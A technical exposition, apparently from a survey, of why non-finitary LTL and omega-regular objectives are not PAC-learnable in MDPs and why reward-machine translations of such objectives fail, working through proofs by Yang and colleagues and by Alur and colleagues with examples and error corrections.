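With the printed values, each region has one more state than it has letters for labels. A poor choice for the missing label could spoil an example. For G a, labeling the extra waiting state ¬a would make every run violate the formula, so every policy would be optimal. The theorem still holds, because the lower bound for F h_0 applies to every shape of the hard pair, including the corrected one.

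Two statements in the proof also need care. Yang and colleagues write that a path satisfies φ if and only if it visits h_0. In the accepting case, the only exception is a run that stays in the waiting loop forever, which spells w_a w_b^∞ and satisfies φ without reaching h_0. Such runs have probability 0, so φ and F h_0 still have the same probability of being satisfied. In the proof of Lemma 5, they write that a policy is good for φ if it is good for F h_0. Transferring the lower bound requires the converse, that a policy is good for F h_0 if it is good for φ, which also holds because the probabilities are equal.

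The construction relies on choosing the labels freely, which is allowed because PAC-learnability requires an algorithm that works under every labelling function. In practice, some combinations of propositions may be impossible. The formula G ¬(dock ∧ goal), "never be at the dock and at the goal at once", is not finitary, so it is unlearnable by the theorem. Yet a robot that can only be in one place at a time satisfies it whatever it does. If one knows which letters are impossible, one can remove them and look for uncommittable words among the rest, and this formula then has none.

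### Deterministic Rabin automata

It is not obvious that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. Such a word has to repeat, and a single continuation has to lead to rejection after every repetition. If φ is not a guarantee formula, we know only that φ accepts some infinite word whose every prefix can also be continued into a word that φ rejects. The accepted word need not repeat, and different prefixes might need different continuations.

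To find one, Yang and colleagues translate the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton. This is a machine with finitely many states that reads an infinite word one letter at a time, and its current state and the next letter determine its next state. Because the word never ends, acceptance depends on which states the machine visits infinitely often. The automaton has a list of pairs, each with an "avoid" set and a "visit" set of states. It accepts a word if, for at least one pair, it enters the avoid set only finitely often and enters some state in the visit set infinitely often.

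Every LTL formula has an automaton of this type that accepts exactly the infinite words satisfying the formula. Simpler deterministic automata, such as Büchi automata, would not be enough. A Büchi automaton has one set of marked states and accepts a word if it visits that set infinitely often. According to *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (2022), deterministic Büchi automata correspond to the recurrence class and deterministic Rabin automata to the reactivity class, which contains all of LTL. A formula such as F G a is a persistence formula but not a recurrence formula, so it has no deterministic Büchi automaton.

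A cycle is a path through the automaton that returns to the state where it began. It is accepting if, for some pair, it stays out of the avoid set and passes through the visit set. Otherwise it is rejecting. A run that repeats a cycle forever is accepting exactly when the cycle is. Conversely, after some point, any run visits only the states that it visits infinitely often. Since it keeps returning to each of them, some cycle passes through exactly these states, and the run is accepting exactly when that cycle is.

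Such a cycle may have to pass through the same state more than once. Imagine an automaton that starts in a central state and waits there as long as neither a nor b is true. If a alone is true, it moves to a left state, and if b alone is true, it moves to a right state. From either of these it returns to the centre at the next moment, provided that neither a nor b is true then. Any other input sends it to a trap where it accepts. If it never enters the trap, it accepts if it visits the left state only finitely often or the right state only finitely often. An LTL formula for this automaton is

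F(a ∧ b) ∨ F((a ∨ b) ∧ X(a ∨ b)) ∨ F G ¬a ∨ F G ¬b,

Yang defines a cycle as a path that starts at a state and returns to it, so a cycle may repeat states along the way. In this automaton, staying in the centre is an accepting cycle, and so is a round trip through only the left or only the right state. The rejecting cycles are those that pass through both, such as centre, left, centre, right, centre. If cycles could not repeat states, the automaton would have no rejecting cycle, although it rejects every word that makes it visit both the left and the right state infinitely often. The lemma below would then be false for this formula.

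### Formulas outside the guarantee class

The central claim, Lemma D.2 in the paper's appendix, is that if φ is not a guarantee formula, its automaton has a path from the initial state to an accepting cycle, and from there to a rejecting cycle.

Suppose there were no such accepting cycle. Then, once the automaton enters a state on an accepting cycle, it can never get to a rejecting cycle, so it accepts whatever comes next. On the other hand, if it accepts a word, it must at some point enter a state on an accepting cycle, because the states it visits infinitely often form one. Let L be the set of finite words that take the automaton from its initial state to a state on an accepting cycle. The formula φ accepts an infinite word exactly when one of its prefixes is in L. That is the definition of a guarantee formula, which contradicts the assumption. (If there are no reachable accepting cycles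 at all, L is empty and φ is always false, which is also a guarantee formula.)

In this argument, the Rabin automaton has become a machine that accepts as soon as it reaches certain states. *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages* (2022) reports a theorem by Černá and Pelánek that such machines characterize exactly the guarantee (also called co-safety) properties that finite automata can recognize.

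The four words can now be read off the automaton:

- w_a takes it from the initial state to a state s on the accepting cycle.
- w_b takes it once round the accepting cycle, from s back to s.
- w_c takes it from s to a state on the rejecting cycle.
- w_d takes it once round the rejecting cycle.

If the path to the rejecting cycle leaves the accepting cycle at some other state, w_c first follows the accepting cycle to that state.

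The formula accepts w_a w_b^∞, since the automaton goes round the accepting cycle forever. After w_a w_b^i the automaton is in state s for every i, so w_c takes it to the rejecting cycle and w_d keeps it there. The formula therefore rejects w_a w_b^i w_c w_d^∞ for every i, and w_a w_b^∞ is an uncommittable accepting word. A single continuation is enough because the automaton has finite memory, and state s does not record how many times w_b was repeated.

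The proof relies on "exactly when" in the definition of a guarantee formula. In the thesis, Yang writes only that a word satisfies the formula "if" one of its prefixes is in L. Read literally, this would make every formula a guarantee formula, because L could be empty and the condition would never apply. *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic* (2023) defines both guarantee and safety with "if and only if", and Yang's proof establishes this stronger condition, so the error is only in the wording.

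### Formulas outside the safety class

If φ is not a safety formula, the roles of accepting and rejecting cycles are reversed. By Lemma D.3, the automaton then has a reachable rejecting cycle from which a path leads to an accepting cycle. Suppose there were no such cycle. Once the automaton entered a state on a rejecting cycle, it could never accept, and every rejected word would eventually bring it to such a state. Let L now be the set of finite words that leave the automaton in a state that is not on any rejecting cycle. A word would satisfy φ exactly when all its prefixes were in L, so φ would be a safety formula, which contradicts the assumption.

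Reading the four words off the rejecting cycle and the accepting cycle, in that order, gives an uncommittable rejecting word.

A shorter way to get this word is to negate φ. If φ is not a safety formula, then ¬φ is not a guarantee formula, so ¬φ has an uncommittable accepting word. Negation swaps accepted and rejected words, so the same four finite words give φ an uncommittable rejecting word.

The finitary formulas are exactly those in both the guarantee and safety classes, so a non-finitary formula lies outside at least one of them. It therefore has at least one uncommittable word, and one such word is enough to prove the lower bound. This completes the negative half of the theorem.

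The converse is also true, although the proof does not need it. Suppose φ is a guarantee formula and accepts w_a w_b^∞. Then this word has a finite prefix whose every continuation satisfies φ. For large enough i, w_a w_b^i begins with that prefix, so all of its continuations satisfy φ too. So a guarantee formula has no uncommittable accepting word. By the same reasoning, a safety formula has no uncommittable rejecting word. A formula is therefore finitary if and only if it has no uncommittable word of either kind.

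A program can therefore test whether a formula is learnable by building its automaton and checking whether any reachable accepting cycle leads to a rejecting one, or vice versa. This is possible because the cycles in a finite automaton can pass through only finitely many sets of states. The test depends on a formula's meaning rather than its syntax. For example, F a ∨ G ¬a contains both "eventually" and "always", but every word satisfies it. Its automaton has no reachable rejecting cycle, so the test correctly classifies the formula as finitary.

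### Four formulas worked out

The table gives uncommittable words for four formulas. Here req stands for a request, ans for an answer, and "silence" for a moment with neither. The last formula says that every request is eventually answered.

| Formula | Kind of word | w_a | w_b | w_c | w_d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G a | Accepting | empty | a | empty | ¬a |
| F a | Rejecting | empty | ¬a | empty | a |
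| F G a | Accepting | empty | a | empty | ¬a |
| F G a | Rejecting | empty | ¬a | empty | a |
| G(req → F ans) | Accepting | empty | silence | req | silence |
| G(req → F ans) | Rejecting | req | silence | ans | silence |

For G a ("always a"), the automaton needs two states, intact and broken. It starts in intact and stays there as long as it reads a. At the first ¬a it moves to broken and never leaves. Its one pair has broken as the avoid set and intact as the visit set. The loop at intact is an accepting cycle, the loop at broken is a rejecting cycle, and a single ¬a leads from the first to the second. The general recipe gives ¬a for both w_c and w_d, but w_c can be empty, because ¬a followed by repeated ¬a is the same as ¬a repeated. The hard pair then has three states. The waiting state and the goal side are labeled a, and the other side is labeled ¬a. If a means "dry", the robot at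 the gate is dry while it waits, and when the gate opens it rolls onto dry ground or into water, depending on which way it is facing. There is no uncommittable rejecting word, because no path leads out of broken.

For F a ("eventually a"), the automaton starts in a searching state, stays there while it reads ¬a, and moves permanently to a found state when it reads a. The visit set contains only the found state, and the avoid set is empty. The loop at the searching state is the rejecting cycle, and a path leads from it to an accepting cycle. Labeling the waiting state and the other side with ¬a, and the goal side with a, gives the simple hard pair for F h, with a in place of h. No path leads out of the found state, so there is no uncommittable accepting word.

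For F G a ("from some point on always a"), the automaton needs only two states, which record whether the last letter was a or ¬a. It accepts if it enters the ¬a state only finitely often. Each state has a loop and leads to the other, so the formula has both accepting and rejecting uncommittable words. An endless sequence of a's satisfies the formula and an endless sequence of ¬a's violates it, but switching permanently to the other letter at any point reverses the result.

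A single ¬a violates G a, but F G a can still hold after any finite number of them. The continuation for F G a must therefore contain ¬a infinitely often, for example at every second step. With the words in the table, the accepting case gives the same labelled pair as G a. Every run on that pair satisfies both formulas or neither, so the same two MDPs defeat a learner for either formula. Likewise, the rejecting case gives the same labelled pair as F a.

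For G(req → F ans), the automaton has an idle state and a pending state. It moves from idle to pending when it reads a request without an answer, and back to idle when it reads an answer. It accepts if it visits idle infinitely often. Silence, meaning neither a request nor an answer, leaves the state unchanged, so it produces an accepting cycle at idle and a rejecting cycle at pending.

Silence forever satisfies this formula because there is no request to answer, but a single request at any time, followed by endless silence, violates it. The hard pair has four states. The waiting state and the goal side are silent. On the other side, the agent meets a request in q_0 and then stays forever in q_1, which is silent. To do well, the agent has to avoid triggering a request that will never be answered.

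An unanswered request gives the uncommittable rejecting word, and a later answer reverses it. Here the hard pair has five states:

- g_0 has the label req, and g_1 is a silent waiting state with a loop to itself.
- h_0 has the label ans, and h_1 is silent forever.
- q_0 is silent forever.

Suppose a customer orders a parcel and the robot waits at the gate with it. One direction leads to the customer and the other to a dead end. If the gate opens after three silent moments and the robot is facing the right way, the run reads req, silence, silence, silence, ans, and then silence forever. If it is facing the wrong way, the run reads req and then silence forever. The request stays open however long the robot waits, and whether the robot satisfies the formula depends on the direction it faces at the exit. The printed numbers for l, v and n would give this pair eight states instead of five.

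### Properties that LTL cannot express

The proof uses the LTL formula only to obtain its automaton, and the rest of the argument depends on the automaton's cycles. The negative result therefore also holds for omega-regular properties, the properties of infinite words that finite automata can recognize, which include everything LTL can express and more. *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* notes that every deterministic omega-regular automaton has an equivalent deterministic Rabin automaton, which is all the proof requires.

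Yang and colleagues state their theorem only for LTL, but this extension follows from their proof. In *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023) claim more broadly that no PAC algorithm is possible for undiscounted, infinite-horizon properties if the sample bound may depend only on ε, δ and the number of state-action pairs. They cite Yang and colleagues and Alur and colleagues, whose results they describe as specific to LTL. The automaton argument proves the claim for omega-regular properties.

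The property "a is true at every even-numbered moment", with no condition on the odd ones, is outside LTL. An automaton checking it has to track whether the current moment is even or odd, and LTL cannot express this kind of counting. According to *A first-order logic characterization of safety and co-safety languages*, the safety properties LTL captures are exactly those recognized by counter-free automata, which cannot count repetitions of a word in a cycle. The lower bound does not depend on this distinction. A sequence of a's satisfies the even-moment property, and switching to ¬a forever violates it at the next even moment, so the three-state pair for G a works here too.

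Going beyond LTL adds no new finitary properties, because LTL can express all of them. If the first H letters settle a property, one can list the acceptable beginnings and write the list as a formula using "and", "not" and nested "next" operators, though the formula can be extremely long.

This proof does not work as it stands for properties that no finite automaton can recognize. One such property holds for words that begin with some positive number of a's, then the same number of b's, then a c. It is not finitary, because the number of a's has no upper limit. An endless sequence of a's violates the property, and a continuation that satisfies it after i a's must contain at least i b's, so no fixed continuation works for every i. In fact, this property has no uncommittable word.

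This objective is still not PAC-learnable, but the hard pair needs a small change. The waiting state now has the label a, and the goal side begins with a state labelled b, where the agent can stay or move on to c at each step. A policy with memory can count the a's before the exit and then stay in the b state for the same number of moments. The other side has the label a forever, so the agent can succeed only by exiting to the goal side. A policy's success probabilities in M1 and M2 then add up to at most 1, while the best policy in each MDP still succeeds with probability 1, so the same lower bound follows.

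## A separate proof for safety formulas

In November 2021, the same month Yang and colleagues posted their proof, a group at the University of Pennsylvania proved part of the same result in a different way. *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) shows that no PAC algorithm exists for safety formulas. The proof grew out of the observation that a tiny error in a transition probability can make a safe policy appear to have no chance of staying safe.

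### Robust specifications

Many learning algorithms estimate the transition probabilities from samples and then compute the best policy for the estimated model. This works only if a policy that is optimal in a slightly wrong model is still good in the true environment. Alur and colleagues call an objective with this property robust.

Say that two MDPs are η-close if they have the same states, actions, starting state and labels, and no transition probability differs by more than η. A specification is robust if, for every MDP M and every ε > 0, there is some η > 0 such that every policy that is optimal in an MDP η-close to M is ε-optimal in M. (Readers who consult the paper should note that it writes δ for η, and p for the failure probability δ.)

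Discounted rewards are robust, by the Simulation Lemma, but safety formulas are not. Suppose a robot stands on a platform in a lake, and its task is G dry, "always stay dry". In the true environment, standing still always keeps it dry, and jumping always lands it in the water, where it stays. In a slightly wrong model, the robot slips into the water with probability η at each step when it stands still, and when it jumps, it lands with probability η on an island, where it stays dry forever.

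In the model, a robot that only ever stands still eventually falls into the water, so this policy has satisfaction probability 0. The best policy is to jump immediately, which succeeds with probability η. But in the true environment, a jump always ends in the water. Every policy that is optimal in the model therefore has satisfaction probability 0 in the true environment, where standing still has probability 1. This is Theorem 7, and it holds however small η is.

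The error in the first probability alone is enough to make G dry non-robust. If only standing still became risky, every policy would be certain to fail in the model, so all policies, including jumping, would tie for the best. The island breaks the tie in favour of jumping. In the older example by Littman and colleagues, each of two actions keeps the agent in a good state with some probability, and a small enough error can at worst produce a tie. A planner could then still pick the right action by luck, but in the new example it will always pick the wrong one.

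With a discounted reward, the same error does little harm. If the robot earns 1 for each dry step and γ is 0.9, standing still is worth 10 in the true environment and 9.91 in a model with η = 0.001. Jumping immediately is worth 1 in the true environment and 1.009 in the model, so standing still is still the better choice in the model.

According to one version of the paper, the same problem led to a mistake in an earlier claim of a PAC algorithm for LTL. The earlier proof assumed that two MDPs with almost equal probabilities have the same accepting end components, which are sets of states where an agent can stay forever while satisfying the formula. The platform is an accepting end component in the true environment but not in the model.

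### Two environments with no good policy in common

The platform example does not show that G dry is unlearnable. In the wrong model, even the best policy succeeds only with probability η, so if η is at most ε, every policy is ε-optimal there. A learner that always returned "stand still" would meet the PAC requirement in both that model and the true environment. Alur and colleagues needed two environments that each have a perfect policy, but not the same one, for their impossibility theorem (Theorem 9 in the final version, Theorem 8 in the first).

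Suppose the robot starts in shelter A. Action a1 keeps it there, and action a2 takes it to shelter B, which it cannot leave by choice. A sound shelter keeps it dry forever. A leaky one floods with probability η at each step and washes the robot into the lake for good. The proof uses three MDPs:

| | Shelter A | Shelter B | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| M_A | Sound | Leaky | Always stay in A |
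| M_B | Leaky | Sound | Move to B immediately |
| M_0 | Sound | Sound | Any |

Take any policy π, and let x be the probability that it keeps choosing a1 forever if shelter A never floods. In M_A, the robot stays dry only if it never moves, because B eventually floods, so π's satisfaction probability is x. In M_B, a robot that never moves gets wet with probability 1, so π's satisfaction probability is at most 1 − x. The two satisfaction probabilities therefore add up to at most 1.

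The best satisfaction probability is 1 in both M_A and M_B, so no policy is ε-optimal in both if ε is below 1/2, as with the hard pair. This is Lemma 2 of the paper.

### The contradiction

In this proof the learner never stops, and it outputs its current policy after every step or reset. Alur and colleagues call the learner a PAC algorithm if, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most N of these policies are not ε-optimal. N may depend only on ε, δ, the numbers of states and actions, and the size of the formula.

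Suppose that such an algorithm exists, and set δ = 0.1 and ε to any value below 1/2. This fixes N, which is the same for all three MDPs. Now let K = 2N + 1, and choose η small enough that (1 − η)^K is at least 0.9. If N is 1,000, then K is 2,001 and η has to be about 0.00005 or less. The contradiction takes four steps:

1. Run the algorithm in M_A. With probability at least 0.9, at most N of its first K policies are bad for M_A. With probability at least 0.9, the robot also sees no flood in the first K steps. Each of these fails with probability at most 0.1, so both hold with probability at least 0.8.
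2. Run the algorithm in M_0 instead. Any sequence of K steps without a flood is at least as likely here as in M_A, because a step in shelter B keeps the robot dry with probability 1 rather than 1 − η. So in M_0, too, at most N of the first K policies are bad for M_A with probability at least 0.8.
3. By the same argument with M_B in place of M_A, at most N of the first K policies in M_0 are bad for M_B with probability at least 0.8.
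4. These two events cannot happen together. If they did, at most 2N of the 2N + 1 policies would be bad for one MDP or the other, and the remaining policy would be ε-optimal in both. The two probabilities can therefore add up to at most 1, but 0.8 + 0.8 is 1.6.

The values 0.9 and 0.8 are only convenient, and a small change to the argument brings it very close to the bound for the hard pair. In M_0, the first K policies always include more than N that are bad for M_A or more than N that are bad for M_B, so at least one of these events has probability 1/2 or more. A sequence of K steps without a flood is at least (1 − η)^K times as likely in the corresponding leaky MDP as in M_0. The algorithm therefore fails in that MDP with probability at least ½ (1 − η)^K, and it follows that

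2N + 1 ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − η).

The right-hand side is the bound in Lemma 3 of Yang and colleagues, with η in place of p. For η = 0.001 and δ = 0.1, N must be at least 804.

### How the two theorems differ

Yang and colleagues compare the theorems in an appendix. There are four differences:

| | Alur and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Some safety formula is unlearnable | Every non-finitary formula is unlearnable |
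| What N limits | Bad policies in an endless run | Samples before the learner returns its one policy |
| Safety formula | A condition on single moments that must always hold | Any formula that some finite prefix refutes whenever it is false |
| Learner's access | Steps and resets | Any state and action, through a generative model |

The most important difference is that Alur and colleagues' theorem leaves open whether other safety formulas are learnable and does not cover "every request is eventually answered" at all. It therefore cannot show that the learnable formulas are exactly the finitary ones. Read literally, the theorem states only that every algorithm fails on at least one safety formula, possibly a different one for each algorithm. The proof establishes more, because it uses the same formula against every algorithm. The final version of their paper cites Yang and colleagues' result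 as the full characterization.

The same formulas are learnable whether N limits the number of samples or the number of bad policies. Suppose a learner returns one good policy after N samples with probability at least 1 − δ. It can output arbitrary policies while it samples and then repeat the good one forever, so it outputs at most N bad policies. Conversely, suppose a learner outputs at most N bad policies in an endless run with probability at least 1 − δ. If we stop it after N/δ steps and return one of its policies at random, that policy is bad with probability at most 2δ. Starting with δ/2 instead of δ lowers this to δ. Both conversions keep a polynomial bound polynomial. Alur and colleagues do not require N to be polynomial, so their theorem rules out every finite bound.

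The narrower definition of safety excludes formulas that connect different moments, such as G(red → X stop), "whenever the light is red, stop at the next moment". The theorem still holds for the wider definition, because an algorithm that could learn all safety formulas in the wider sense could also learn the narrower class.

The printed definition contains a slip, however. It specifies a set of allowed propositions and requires that no others are ever true. The only proposition in the proof is b, which marks the safe states. Because b is allowed, every run would count as safe, but the proof clearly needs b to be true at every moment. Labelling the unsafe state instead and allowing no propositions would fix the definition.

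A generative model would not help the learner. The proof requires only that each sample reveals a flood with probability at most η, which still holds when the learner can query either shelter directly. Yang and colleagues believed such an extension was possible but did not work it out.

### Adapting the proof to "eventually"

Alur and colleagues remark that their proof can be modified for reachability, the task of eventually reaching some state. The modification requires more than making the lake the goal.

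The same four researchers take this approach in a later tutorial, *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025). They argue that any single policy must have probability 0 of reaching the goal in one of the two MDPs. This is false for randomized policies. Suppose η is 0.001, and at each step in shelter A the robot moves to B with probability 0.00001. If A is the leaky shelter, the robot reaches the lake before it moves to B with probability about 0.99. If B is the leaky one, the robot eventually moves there and then reaches the lake with probability 1. The same policy is therefore nearly optimal in both MDPs.

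The result still holds, but the proof needs another step. As long as the learner sees no flood, its policies do not depend on η. One can therefore choose η afterwards, small enough that a robot that ever moves will almost certainly do so before A floods. The policy above then fails if A is the leaky shelter. The proof for the hard pair does not need this step, because a policy's two success probabilities add up to 1 for every p.

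### Limit-average rewards

The proof has a corollary for limit-average rewards, where the agent tries to maximize its average reward per step over an infinite run. A safety formula can be expressed this way by giving the agent 1 at every step until the first violation and 0 from then on. A run that is safe forever then has a long-run average of 1, and any other run has an average of 0, however late the violation comes. A policy's expected average therefore equals its probability of satisfying the formula. Alur and colleagues conclude that limit-average rewards are not robust and that no PAC algorithm exists for them.

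One version of the paper also credits Kearns and Singh with an efficient PAC algorithm for limit-average rewards. The two claims are compatible only because Kearns and Singh's bound depends on the mixing time, which the definition of a PAC algorithm does not allow.

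## Why rewards cannot replace the formula without knowledge of the environment

Algorithms with PAC guarantees exist for discounted rewards, so one could convert an LTL formula into rewards, run one of these algorithms, and use the policy it returns. Many researchers have tried versions of this. The conversion has to work without the transition probabilities, because the learner does not know them. Alur and colleagues defined what such a conversion could look like and proved that several versions of it are impossible.

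### Reward machines

An ordinary reward function depends only on the current step, which is not enough for some tasks. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives via Optimality-Preserving Translation* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car that has to visit a petrol station exactly once. At each step the car can stay at home or drive to the station, from which it returns home. A car that visits the station once and then stays at home has the same long-run average reward as a car that never leaves, because a single trip does not change an average over an infinite run. So no reward function can make only the right policies optimal for the average, even if its designer knows every transition probability.

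A reward machine adds memory. It is a finite automaton that reads the run one step at a time. Its current state and the latest transition in the environment determine the reward for that step and the machine's next state. For the petrol task it needs three states, for no visit, one visit and more than one visit, and it gives a reward of 1 per step only in the "one visit" state. The rewards can then be combined into a discounted sum or a long-run average. An abstract reward machine reads only the labels of the environment's states, so the same machine can run in any environment.

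### Three kinds of conversion

Alur and colleagues distinguish three kinds of conversion, from the simplest to the most demanding:

- A *specification translation* leaves the environment as it is. It takes the states, actions, starting state, labels and formula, and produces a new objective, such as a reward machine. It preserves optimality if, whatever the transition probabilities are, every policy that is optimal for the new objective is also optimal for the formula.
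- A *step-wise sampling-based reduction* may also change the environment. It produces a new MDP, a new objective, and a rule that turns policies for the new MDP into policies for the old one. The learner has to be able to simulate the new MDP by sampling from the old one. Each new step therefore uses at most one old step, and any other random choices in it have probabilities that the reduction fixes in advance.
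- A *robust reduction* also tolerates small errors. For every ε > 0 there is an ε' > 0 such that every ε'-optimal policy in the new MDP becomes an ε-optimal policy for the formula.

The usual example of a step-wise reduction combines the environment's state with a reward machine's state. The combined state includes the machine's memory, so an ordinary reward function is enough.

A step-wise reduction can also end runs at random. Suppose a task has a discount factor of 0.9 in some states and 0.99 in the others. The reduction can use 0.99 everywhere and, in the 0.9 states, multiply the rewards by 1.1 and end the run at each step with probability 1 − 0.9/0.99, or about 0.09. The learner needs only a biased coin to simulate this.

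Every robust reduction preserves optimality. A policy that is optimal in the new MDP is ε'-optimal there for every ε', so it is ε-optimal for the formula at every ε, and therefore optimal for the formula.

### Discounted rewards and delay

Alur and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that no translation of "eventually reach the goal" into a discounted reward machine preserves optimality. Suppose a robot starts with a choice of two actions. The quick action takes it to the goal with probability 0.2 and otherwise to a dead end. The slow action takes it into a waiting loop, which it leaves for the goal with probability p = 0.001 at each step. The slow action is better for the formula because it reaches the goal with probability 1.

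Now give the robot a reward of 1 when it reaches the goal, with a discount factor γ of 0.99. The quick action is worth 0.99 × 0.2, or about 0.20. For the slow action, the robot leaves the loop at the n-th attempt with probability (1 − p)^(n−1) × p, and the average discount for this wait is

Σ γ^n (1 − p)^(n−1) p = γp / (1 − γ + γp),

which is about 0.09. One more factor of 0.99 for the step into the loop hardly changes this. The optimal policy for the rewards therefore takes the quick action and fails four times out of five.

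A higher discount factor would solve the problem in this environment, because the slow action is worth more once γ exceeds 1/(1 + 4p), about 0.996. But if p is one in a million, γ has to exceed 0.999996, and no γ below 1 is high enough for every p.

One could instead pay the robot for waiting in the loop, to make up for the delay. But in an environment where the loop has no exit, the robot might then wait forever and never reach the goal. Alur and colleagues use this conflict to rule out every discounted reward machine:

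1. Take the environment in which the quick action always reaches the goal and the loop has no exit. The rewards must favour the quick action here by some margin.
2. Because of the discount, there is some number of steps t after which all later rewards together are small compared with this margin.
3. Give the loop an exit to the goal that is so rare that the robot is almost certainly still waiting after t steps. The expected reward of the slow action hardly changes, so the quick action still earns more.
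4. Lower the success probability of the quick action very slightly below 1, so that it still earns more. The slow action now has satisfaction probability 1 and the quick action has less, but the rewards favour the quick action.

The translation does not depend on the transition probabilities, so it produces the same rewards in all these environments. The argument does not rely on the machine's finite memory, so it also rules out discounted rewards that depend on the whole history.

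A similar argument works for safety. Suppose the robot earns 0.01 for each dry step. With γ = 0.99, staying dry forever is worth 1. A shelter that floods with probability 0.001 at each step is worth 0.91, although a robot that stays there eventually gets wet with probability 1. A jump that leads to permanent dry land half the time and into the water otherwise is worth only about 0.5.

### Limit-average rewards

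The long-run average does not penalize delay. By Theorem 2, abstract reward machines with limit-average rewards are enough for reachability and safety. For "eventually reach the goal", the machine gives a reward of 0 at every step until the robot reaches the goal and 1 from then on, so the expected average equals the satisfaction probability. In the example above, the slow action has an expected average of 1 and the quick action 0.2. Swapping the two rewards gives the previous section's encoding of safety.

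For "b is true infinitely often", however, no single abstract machine works in every environment (Theorem 3). The obvious machine gives a reward of 1 whenever b is true, but the formula does not depend on how frequently b is true. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez et al., 2018) makes this point with an example, restated here for health checks. One monitor always runs a check every ten steps, forever. With probability 0.5, another runs a check at every step forever; otherwise, it never runs any. The first monitor satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, but the first has the lower average reward, 0.1 compared with 0.5.

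A machine with more memory could give a reward of 1 on each of the 100 steps after a check. It would rank these two monitors correctly, but it would fail if the regular monitor ran a check only every 10,000 steps.

The proof shows that every abstract machine has such a weakness. If b is always true or never true, the machine eventually repeats a cycle of states. The always-b cycles must have a higher average reward than the never-b cycles, because otherwise the machine would fail in an environment where the agent chooses between keeping b true forever and keeping it false forever. The machine has finitely many cycles, so the difference is at least some fixed positive amount.

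Now let the machine go round a never-b cycle many times, read a single b, return to the cycle, and repeat this forever. This is always possible if the cycle is in a part of the machine that no run can leave. In this run b is true infinitely often, but the average reward is close to that of the never-b cycle. Suppose the agent can choose between getting this run for certain and getting an always-b run with probability slightly below 1. The second option has the higher expected average reward, but the first is more likely to satisfy the formula.

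Theorem 3 concerns machines that read only labels and must work in every environment. Alur and colleagues left open whether one can build a suitable limit-average machine separately for each set of states and actions (Open Problem 1).

### No robust reduction from safety

Theorem 1 applies only if the environment stays fixed. Theorem 8 covers conversions that change the environment, and shows that there is no robust step-wise reduction from "always stay dry" to any robust objective, provided that the new MDP always has an optimal policy. A reduction is robust if it tolerates slightly suboptimal policies, and an objective is robust if it tolerates a slightly wrong model of the environment, as a discounted reward does.

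The proof uses the robot on the platform. Its best policy is to stand still in the true environment, but to jump in a model with errors of size η. Suppose a robust reduction existed.

1. The reduction does not depend on the transition probabilities. It therefore treats the true environment and the wrong model in the same way, and the two new MDPs differ only in their transition probabilities. Since each new step uses at most one old step, these also differ by at most η.
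2. The new objective is robust. If η is small enough, a policy that is optimal in the new version of the model is therefore nearly optimal in the new version of the true environment.
3. The reduction is robust too, so this policy becomes one that is optimal for the original formula in the wrong model and nearly optimal in the true environment.

No such policy exists, because the robot has to jump in the model and must not jump in the true environment.

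For discounted rewards, even a step-wise reduction that only preserves optimality is impossible, which is a stronger result than Alur and colleagues state. The new MDP has finitely many deterministic policies that depend only on the current state, and for discounted rewards one of them is always optimal. As η shrinks towards zero, at least one of these policies must be optimal for infinitely many values of η. Discounted value changes continuously with the transition probabilities, so this policy is also optimal at η = 0. The reduction would then turn this policy into one that is optimal for the formula in both the model and the true environment, which is again impossible.

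Theorem 8 does not follow from the proof that safety formulas have no PAC algorithm, because the definition of a robust reduction lets ε' depend on the transition probabilities. If the right ε' were 0.01 in one environment and one in a billion in another, the reduction could still be robust, but a learner would not know which accuracy to request. It therefore could not combine the reduction with a PAC algorithm for discounted rewards to get a PAC algorithm for safety. Theorem 8 is needed to rule out such a reduction.

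### What the PAC theorem rules out

Yang and colleagues' theorem in turn covers cases that Theorem 8 does not. They do not discuss reward reductions in general, but their result has a simple corollary. Suppose that somebody has a reduction from an LTL formula φ to a reward task with four properties:

- The reward task has a PAC algorithm.
- The size of the new MDP, the discount factor and the range of the rewards depend only on φ and on the numbers of states and actions.
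- The required accuracy ε' depends only on these quantities and on ε.
- Each new step uses at most some fixed number of old steps.

A learner could then compute ε', run the PAC algorithm on the new MDP with accuracy ε' and failure probability δ, and convert the resulting policy back. With probability at least 1 − δ, the converted policy would be ε-optimal for φ. The learner could also calculate the number of samples beforehand, without knowing the transition probabilities. This would be a PAC algorithm for φ, so φ must be finitary.

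For each non-finitary formula, every reduction therefore lacks at least one of the four properties, whether or not the reward objective is robust.

On the hard pair, the discounted reward lost by choosing the wrong action shrinks with p. If the agent receives a reward of 1 when it reaches h, a policy that chooses a1 with the same probability at every waiting step has a discounted value equal to its satisfaction probability multiplied by γp / (1 − γ + γp), the average discount for the wait. The perfect policy's value is exactly this average discount, and the policy that always picks the wrong action has value 0. The table shows the difference between these two values.

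| Exit probability p | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0098 | 0.091 | 0.50 |
| One in a million | 0.00010 | 0.0010 | 0.0099 |

With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, even the worst policy has a discounted reward within 0.01 of the optimum. The discounted reward preserves optimality in this pair, since the right action is best for every γ. The only difficulty is that a learner needs to know p to choose a small enough ε' or a high enough γ. A higher γ also makes the reward task harder, because rewards further in the future then matter.

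Policies with memory make the problem much worse. Suppose the agent takes the right action for the first 1,000 steps and the wrong one from then on. With the same γ and p, it loses only about 0.0000004 of discounted value, but it reaches h with probability less than 0.1. To guarantee that every policy with nearly optimal reward reaches h with probability 0.9, ε' would have to be below 10^−103. Algorithms for discounted rewards usually return policies without memory, which avoids this particular problem.

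### Schemes that depend on a parameter

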